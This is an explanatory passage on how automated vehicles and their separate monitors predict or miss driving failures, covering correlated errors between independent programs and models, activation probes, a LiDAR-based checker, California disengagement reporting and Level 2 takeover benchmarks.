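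*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) explains why a car needs a supervisor separate from its main channel. If the main channel detects its own critical error, it carries out a safety manoeuvre. The supervisor must take over when the error prevents the main channel from recognising or handling the problem. A probe can help the main channel detect more of its errors, but it can't replace the supervisor, because the probe's only input comes from the network that may have gone wrong.

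A simple checker has to leave wide safety margins, so it may block a left turn that the policy would have completed safely. If developers let the policy overrule the checker in such cases, they would lose its protection whenever the policy is confidently wrong.

### The failures that remain

Suppose a policy fails 100 times. In 60 of these failures, the scene looks hard, as a crowded junction in heavy rain would. In the other 40, the policy misreads the scene as ordinary, and these include the confident errors that uncertainty measures don't flag. A predictor that catches 95% of the first group and 20% of the second catches 57 and 8 failures, or 65 in all. Of the 35 failures it misses, 32 are in scenes the policy misread.

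A second predictor with the same strengths and weaknesses would catch 95% of the 3 remaining failures in hard-looking scenes and 20% of the 32 in misread scenes, or about 9 of the 35. That leaves 26, whereas only about 12 would be left if it caught 65% of the 35, matching its overall rate. The second predictor does this poorly even if the two predictors' misses are unrelated within each kind of scene. A predictor that catches a third of the failures in hard-looking scenes and half of those in misread scenes would catch only 40 failures by itself, but 17 of the remaining 35.

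Adding predictors also adds false alarms. If two predictors each raise false alarms on 5% of safe frames, and never on the same frames, the driver gets false alarms on 10% of safe frames.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind of overlap for several object detectors running side by side. The coverage score is the share of detections that at least one detector gets right, and the certainty score is the share that all of them get right, both averaged over images. If two detectors both find the van, only one finds a cyclist and neither finds the pedestrian, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The system's reliability must lie between those values however it combines the two outputs, because no voting rule can restore a pedestrian that every detector missed. Developers could apply the same measure to failure predictors.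 In the example of 100 failures, coverage is 74% with the similar predictor and 82% with the one that catches only 40 by itself.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. A car or aircraft could then run every version and follow the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions do fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with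 those of a reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. One way to decide whether three radar points lie on a straight line is to calculate the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Students from different universities made the same mistakes.

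*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Misread scenes are likewise hard for both of the similar predictors in the example above.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may help less than independence would predict, not that they are useless, and they warned that other programs might give different results. The comparison with a driving policy and its checker is also imperfect, because all 27 programs did the same job, whereas a checker can have an easier one. But a checker that has to detect pedestrians itself has the same perception problem as the policy.

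*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that diverse designs can bring significant gains, though usually much smaller than independence would give. It cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the main systems because they were not diverse.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot easily show how independently two very reliable components fail. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours and a checker misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. If their failures are independent, an uncaught error should occur once in a million hours. If joint failures are ten times as common, it should occur once in 100,000 hours. Distinguishing these rates would take several hundred thousand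 hours of fleet driving.

### Models trained separately

Separately trained networks can share mistakes too. The best measurements come from language models, because researchers can easily give hundreds of them the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of tests and 60% in another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. In one collection, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models tended to agree more often on wrong answers.

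*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models would often agree anyway. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so inputs that are hard for all models do not seem to explain the trend. Changing the network's architecture may not be enough to prevent it.

These studies partly measure whether models give the same wrong answer, which matters less for a failure alarm. If two predictors both miss a pedestrian, it doesn't matter what each mistook her for. How the predictors are combined also matters. On a set of questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.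 A car can brake when any one predictor raises an alarm, so it could benefit from a predictor that disagrees with the rest, but it would also brake for that predictor's false alarms.

### What separation changes

A separate network can still have much in common with the policy. The table shows which predictors might detect the pedestrian, depending on why the policy missed her. LiDAR is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

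| Why the policy missed her | Probe on activations | New network, same camera and training drives | New network, same camera, other training drives | LiDAR with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance differences in training | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Few similar people in the training drives | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Glare in the camera | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
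| A parked lorry in front of her | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

BMW's camera predictor used its own network and learned from recorded failures, so it could in principle have caught some perception errors that a probe would inherit from the policy. But a camera network trained on the same drives as the policy may never have learned to recognise the rare objects that the policy misses.

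Developers can also run the policy's own detector on a mirrored copy of the image and compare the detections with those from the original. *Failing to Learn* (2017), a study of objects that driving systems miss, mentions this among earlier ways to evaluate vision systems. The comparison may expose some chance errors, but the detector may miss the same object in both images because of glare or gaps in its training.

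The entries for the probe are "unlikely" rather than "impossible" because a probe doesn't always need to detect the pedestrian to predict the failure. If it was trained on failures in low sun, glare may raise its failure score. The policy may also represent the pedestrian too weakly to count as a detection but strongly enough for a probe to find.

A safety driver's takeovers can also teach either kind of predictor about scenes in which the policy misses a pedestrian. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that people and networks often fail differently. For example, small image changes that reliably fool classifiers affect people much less often, and only under severe time limits. Takeovers may therefore show the predictor some of what the policy misses, though a safety driver can't react to someone hidden behind a lorry.

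### What a probe inherits from the planner

Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct driving evidence on whether a predictor inherits the planner's blind spots. They examined collisions with road users that the planner had not detected. The token-only RiskMonitor ranked these collisions about as well as others, which supports the view that a planner's misreading of a scene can leave traces in its activations.

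However, the traces were often too weak to trigger an alarm, most clearly on UniAD. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 10% of safe frames, even the version with geometry caught few of these collisions on UniAD. UniAD passes only the road users it is tracking to its later stages, so much of the evidence about untracked ones may be lost before it reaches the monitor. In one simulated drive, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, RiskMonitor gave no warning, and the car crashed.

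How much a probe shares the policy's blind spots therefore depends on where it is attached. A probe on earlier image features might find evidence of the bus that UniAD's later stages discard, but it would have to learn to recognise danger from less processed data.

Xiong and colleagues also retrained the later stage of the UniAD and VAD planners five times from different starting weights, then had the copies vote using the overlap rule. Average precision rose from 0.366 to 0.427 on UniAD but fell from 0.379 to 0.304 on VAD. The benefit may have been inconsistent because retraining only the later stage does little to correct errors from the earlier one.

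None of the monitors in these tests had its own sensor, so we can't tell from the results how many of the missed road users a separate perception system would have found. There is little direct evidence on that question. In robot manipulation, detectors with different inputs can still catch many of the same failures. Huang and colleagues found that ActProbe, which uses planned actions, caught most of the failures that SAFE and an image-based detector caught, along with others that those two missed.

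A direct comparison in driving would test three predictors on the same drives at the same false-alarm rate: a probe on the policy's activations, a separate network trained on the same camera images, and a predictor with its own LiDAR. The important result would be which failures each one missed, especially those involving road users the policy had not detected, because two predictors with the same AUROC could miss very different failures.

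### A checker with its own sensor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied a monitor that shared neither a sensor nor a network with the policy. An end-to-end policy drove a car in CARLA, while the monitor used LiDAR and fixed rules, with no machine learning, to detect obstacles and brake.

They saved the policy at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 drives. Each drive continued until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the drives with the monitor and allowed it to brake during the last two seconds before a crash. Coverage here means the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth, the two that crashed least on their own:

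| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The policy became safer when driving without the monitor, but the car with the monitor became slightly more dangerous in all four conditions. The policy had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were hard for the monitor to predict. Although the monitor used a separate sensor, its misses were not independent of the policy's.

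If the monitor's coverage had stayed the same as on the earlier version, the later version would have crashed 0.107 times per kilometre with the monitor, averaged over the four conditions. The actual rate was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the policy and the monitor together after every update.

They present the result as proof that such a decline can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. All five versions came from training one policy, which crashed far more often than any real car could. Coverage also doesn't distinguish between the monitor failing to detect an obstacle and braking without preventing the crash. The test left out accidents that unnecessary braking might cause, such as rear-end collisions.

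The monitor's rules stayed fixed while the policy changed. A predictor retrained on the later policy's failures might have recovered some of the lost coverage, but only if its inputs contained evidence of the crashes that the LiDAR monitor could not prevent.

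## How often automated vehicles notice their own failures on the road

Researchers can count every crash in a simulator, including those that no monitor predicted, but nobody has a comparable count of failures on public roads. The closest substitute is a record of whether the vehicle or a person ended automated driving each time. If the vehicle gave up control, some part of it had detected trouble, but if a safety driver took over, the vehicle had often missed the problem or detected it too late.

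When an automated car detects trouble, the driving policy may not be the part that detected it. Cars on the road combine learned networks with fixed rules, fault monitors and sometimes remote staff, and safety checks of this kind triggered the automatic disengagements in BMW's fleet. If a car stops because its hardware monitor detected a failed sensor, the stop doesn't show that the policy can predict its own errors, such as misjudging a van.

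### Who ends automated driving in California

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles on its roads to report their disengagements every year. Under the California Code of Regulations, companies had to state whether the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator or another party initiated each one. Khan, LeMaster and Najm analysed these reports for the US Department of Transportation in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024). Human drivers initiated about 89% of the 8,216 disengagements in 2022 and 84% of the 6,562 in 2023. Automated systems initiated 937 in 2022 and 1,087 in 2023.

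Human drivers also initiated most disengagements in the earlier years of the programme. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) studied the reports from September 2014 to November 2018 and found that humans initiated 75%, according to Khan and colleagues' summary. That figure covers only 5,731 of the 159,840 disengagements in the period. Boggs and colleagues left out about 147,000 from two companies that had described every human takeover with the same phrase, "operator takeover". They also left out planned tests, disengagements in parking facilities and cases where they could not tell who had initiated the disengagement.

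Humans initiated a larger share of disengagements in 2022 than in the earlier study, but this doesn't show that vehicles became worse at noticing trouble. Apple submitted about 73% of the 2022 reports, so the pooled figure mostly reflects one company's cars and drivers. The other 22 companies submitted about 2,235 reports. Their vehicles could have initiated anywhere from none to 42% of those disengagements, depending on how many of the 937 system-initiated ones were Apple's.

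The latest figures cover the year to November 2025. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) gives the total mileage but doesn't break down disengagements by company or initiator. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the department's data to compare companies and reported that Waymo drove about 3.35 million test miles, Zoox 1.21 million and Nuro 157,561. Nuro had 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles the year before.

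Consumer Watchdog took the change as a bad sign for Nuro's technology. It might be, but Nuro could also have tested on harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a disengagement rate reflects both the system and the conditions a company chose for testing. The California DMV also warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

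### Why the vehicle's share is not a detection rate

The reports include takeovers that were not failures and leave out failures that nobody noticed, so we cannot conclude from them that automated vehicles notice between 11% and 25% of their own failures.

Suppose a policy is about to fail 100 times in a year. The car detects 30 of these failures, the safety driver catches 50, and nobody notices the other 20, which happen to end harmlessly. The driver also takes over 150 times when the car would have managed. The company reports 230 disengagements, of which the car initiated 13%. If the company leaves out the 150 unnecessary takeovers, it reports 80, and the car's share rises to 38%. The car detected 30% of its failures in both cases, but nobody could calculate that from either report because both omit the 20 unnoticed failures.

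Khan and colleagues note that many drivers took over from the automated system out of caution, because their companies had told them to do so when in any doubt. Each company also had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and disregarded the cases with no bad outcome.

A cautious driver may also intervene before the car's own monitor has time to raise an alarm. If the driver brakes two seconds before a collision and the monitor would have raised an alarm half a second later, the report records a human intervention. The human share of interventions is therefore an uncertain measure of how often the monitor misses failures, even among the failures that drivers did prevent.

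The share of disengagements initiated by humans could also fall as driverless testing grows, even if the cars become no better at detecting trouble, because a driverless car has no safety driver to initiate one. According to the California State Assembly, 4.192 million of the 9 million test miles in the latest reporting year were driverless. Companies do not have to report disengagements at all when they operate under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service. Waymo has such a permit and, according to the Assembly, has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023.

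The reports are also a poor record of requests for help, because their fields cover who ended automated driving, where and why. If a driverless car requests confirmation from remote staff that a junction is clear, receives an answer and drives on, it has not disengaged, even though part of its system detected uncertainty.

### Broken parts and poor judgement

Failures differ in how easily a vehicle can detect them. Khan and colleagues describe a study of more than 2,500 California disengagements from 2021 that separates faults, in which hardware or software breaks, from insufficiencies, in which everything runs as designed but the design is not good enough. For example, the car may miss an object or wrongly predict where another vehicle will go. Insufficiencies caused 69% of the disengagements and faults caused 14%. In another 8%, the system correctly disengaged by itself when there was no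 hazard. The cause of the rest was unclear.

Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 and 2023. Wrong predictions of what other road users would do accounted for about 24% of disengagements with a known cause, planning problems for 21% and perception problems for 17%. Hardware, software and other system problems made up 17%.

A conventional monitor can detect a dead sensor or an unresponsive program, but it has no comparable sign to look for when a working network misjudges the speed of an oncoming van. A probe or an outside predictor would mostly have to catch failures of this second kind, which dominate the California record. A breakdown of causes by initiator would therefore be more informative than the overall share. If vehicles mainly ended automated driving because of faults, while drivers mainly corrected bad predictions and plans, the 1,087 system-initiated disengagements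 of 2023 would mainly be evidence of good fault monitors.

The company descriptions are a weak basis for analysis. Only 542 of the 14,778 descriptions from the two years were distinct, because companies reused wording. Bosch wrote 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions for 2023 and gave vehicle control as the cause in most of them, which made control the most common cause among the distinct descriptions that year.

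### What California will count instead

California adopted rules in 2026 that change what companies report. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new measures. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to count system failures instead of disengagements so that companies would not have to report routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

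This should remove many of the cautious takeovers. The version the department proposed in February defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This definition leaves much less to a company's judgement than "disengagement" did.

The new rules may, however, provide less data for studying failure prediction. If companies interpret "system failure" as a malfunction, they may not count errors by a policy that is working as designed. Suppose the policy misjudges a van and turns left in front of it, and the van brakes hard but nobody is hurt. The automated car has not braked, stopped working or crashed. Under the old rules, if a safety driver had intervened during that turn, there would have been a record naming the driver as the initiator.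 Records of immobilised vehicles may partly make up for this, since a driverless car that stops because it cannot continue has at least detected that something is wrong.

### Anticipating a takeover

The most common form of automation in privately owned cars, called Level 2, controls steering and speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people, nearly all of it with openpilot recording. It contains 1,793 takeovers, moments when the assistance switched off and the driver resumed control.

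In 92.5% of the takeovers, the driver had braked, accelerated or steered during the three seconds before the assistance switched off. Wang, Li and colleagues treat the other 7.5% as initiated by the system. These figures don't show how often the car detected a problem first, because a driver who brakes in response to a warning is counted in the 92.5%.

The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can use the previous five seconds of data to predict whether the driver will take over in the next three. One version includes the driver's pedal and steering inputs. The other removes them and uses only data that end at least a second before the driver acts. The second version therefore measures anticipation, while a model can do well on the first by detecting that the driver is already braking.

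| | Driver's actions visible | Before the driver acts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time windows that precede a takeover | 12.0% | 3.5% |
| PR-AUC, vehicle signals only | 0.479 | 0.056 |
| PR-AUC, best model | 0.514 | 0.070 |
| Takeovers caught with one false alarm per hour | 28% | 2% at most |

A model that guessed at random would have a PR-AUC about equal to the share in the first row. The best anticipation score is twice that level, but the model still predicted almost no takeovers at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Adding road and cabin video, or a full minute of history, did not raise the score above 0.070. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the recorded signals contain little information about coming takeovers, and suggest that measuring the driver's gaze or physiology might help.

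These results are much less encouraging than those of the BMW fleet predictors, which Kuhn tested on equal numbers of disengagements and ordinary drives. They also come from drivers who were not in the training data. But a takeover in a private car is often not a failure. For example, a driver may take back control to turn off the main road and buy petrol, and a predictor could not infer that plan from the policy's activations or the traffic.

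In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) reviewed 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers by hand. They removed unclear cases and those in which the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping at a red light or stop sign that the system could not handle, which left 6,206 takeovers (38%). BATON has no such filter, so its low anticipation scores show that people's decisions to take over are hard to predict, but they are weaker evidence that a policy's failures are hard to predict.

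### What openpilot predicts about itself

BATON also includes a rare on-road test of a driving policy that issues its own warnings. The network that drives openpilot also outputs the probability that the system will be disengaged within each of several time periods. This is self-prediction in one of the stricter senses, because the policy's own network computes the score.

Wang, Li and colleagues recovered openpilot's predictions from the logs of 26 drives, five of them in the test set. On 1,458 time windows from those five drives, the predictions had a PR-AUC of 0.293, compared with 0.122 for random guessing. A separate model trained on vehicle signals reached 0.771 on the same windows.

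Much of the separate model's large advantage over openpilot probably came from recognising takeovers that had already begun, because it received the driver's pedal and steering signals. Openpilot's score may have benefited in a similar way, if the driver's first movement of the wheel changed the camera's view. The comparison also used openpilot's predictions for the next four seconds to predict takeovers within three seconds. When the experimenters restricted the test to moments before the driver acted, only three takeovers remained, and neither predictor did better than chance.

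In 96% of BATON's takeovers, openpilot steered while the manufacturer's cruise control managed the speed. If the cruise control approached a queue too fast and the driver braked, the takeover counted against openpilot's prediction, even though the cruise control had made the mistake. To test whether openpilot can predict its own failures, researchers would need takeovers in which the driver corrected the steering, including enough in which the driver had not yet moved at the time of the prediction.

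### Takeovers that come late

Wang and Zhou's filtered data are closer to a record of failures, because the driver took over while staying in the lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou then measured time to collision in 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. This is the time until the two would meet if neither changed speed.

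In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. The gap keeps shrinking after the driver first touches the pedal, because it takes time to press harder and for the car to slow. A warning one or two seconds earlier could therefore help substantially in such cases. Liang and colleagues' probe gave about that much warning in simulation when it caught a failure.

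Wang and Zhou also found a sign of trouble that requires no access to the assistance system's network. They first modelled how people brake in response to speed, distance and looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car closing at 4 metres per second has a looming of 0.2 per second at 20 metres and 0.4 at 10 metres. They fitted the model to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after a takeover. Then, for stretches of assisted driving, they simulated how a person would have driven for one second from the same starting point, behind the same vehicle.

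Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car produced more looming than a simulated human driver would have. The stretches of driving used for comparison began at similar speeds and had no takeover nearby. This result gives some support to predicting failures from outside the driving policy, using the car's motion and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Looming may explain little of BATON's broader test, where most takeovers could have other causes. The signal measures departure from human driving, so it may identify approaches that make people uncomfortable as well as those that would have ended in a crash.

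### Silent failures

Drivers who take over from a Level 2 system often get no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, study silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard or plans a path that conflicts with it. They think these failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars than failures that trigger a takeover request. This expectation is reasonable but has not been measured. A silent failure that the driver corrects looks like any other takeover the driver initiates, and one that causes no harm may leave no trace.

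Crashes reveal some of the failures that automated vehicles do not notice. Wang, He and colleagues cite the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, as cases in which a perception failure became dangerous because the person in the driver's seat was unaware of the hazard. In simulator experiments they review, drivers occupied with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often after lane keeping failed silently. In another experiment, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

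A simulator study tested whether drivers could detect silent failures when shown the system's outputs. Each of 48 participants met six hazards that the automation failed to handle. One group had no extra information. The others saw a windscreen display with boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both. If a pedestrian had no box and the planned path ran through her, the driver could infer that the car had not detected her.

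This arrangement makes the driver an outside failure predictor, who can check the policy's outputs on the display against an independent view of the road. Boxes around detected objects improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust in the system more. Wang, He and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. The evidence is preliminary, because the experimenters scripted the failures and had only about six people for each combination of the four display types and day or night.

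Three of the six hazards were also hidden at first. In one, the car turned left at a junction where trees and fences blocked the view of crossing traffic. In another, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. Neither the driver nor the car could see her until she appeared, so a missing box did not indicate a failure. The driver had to treat the parked vehicle as a warning, as a predictor trained on earlier takeovers might learn to do.
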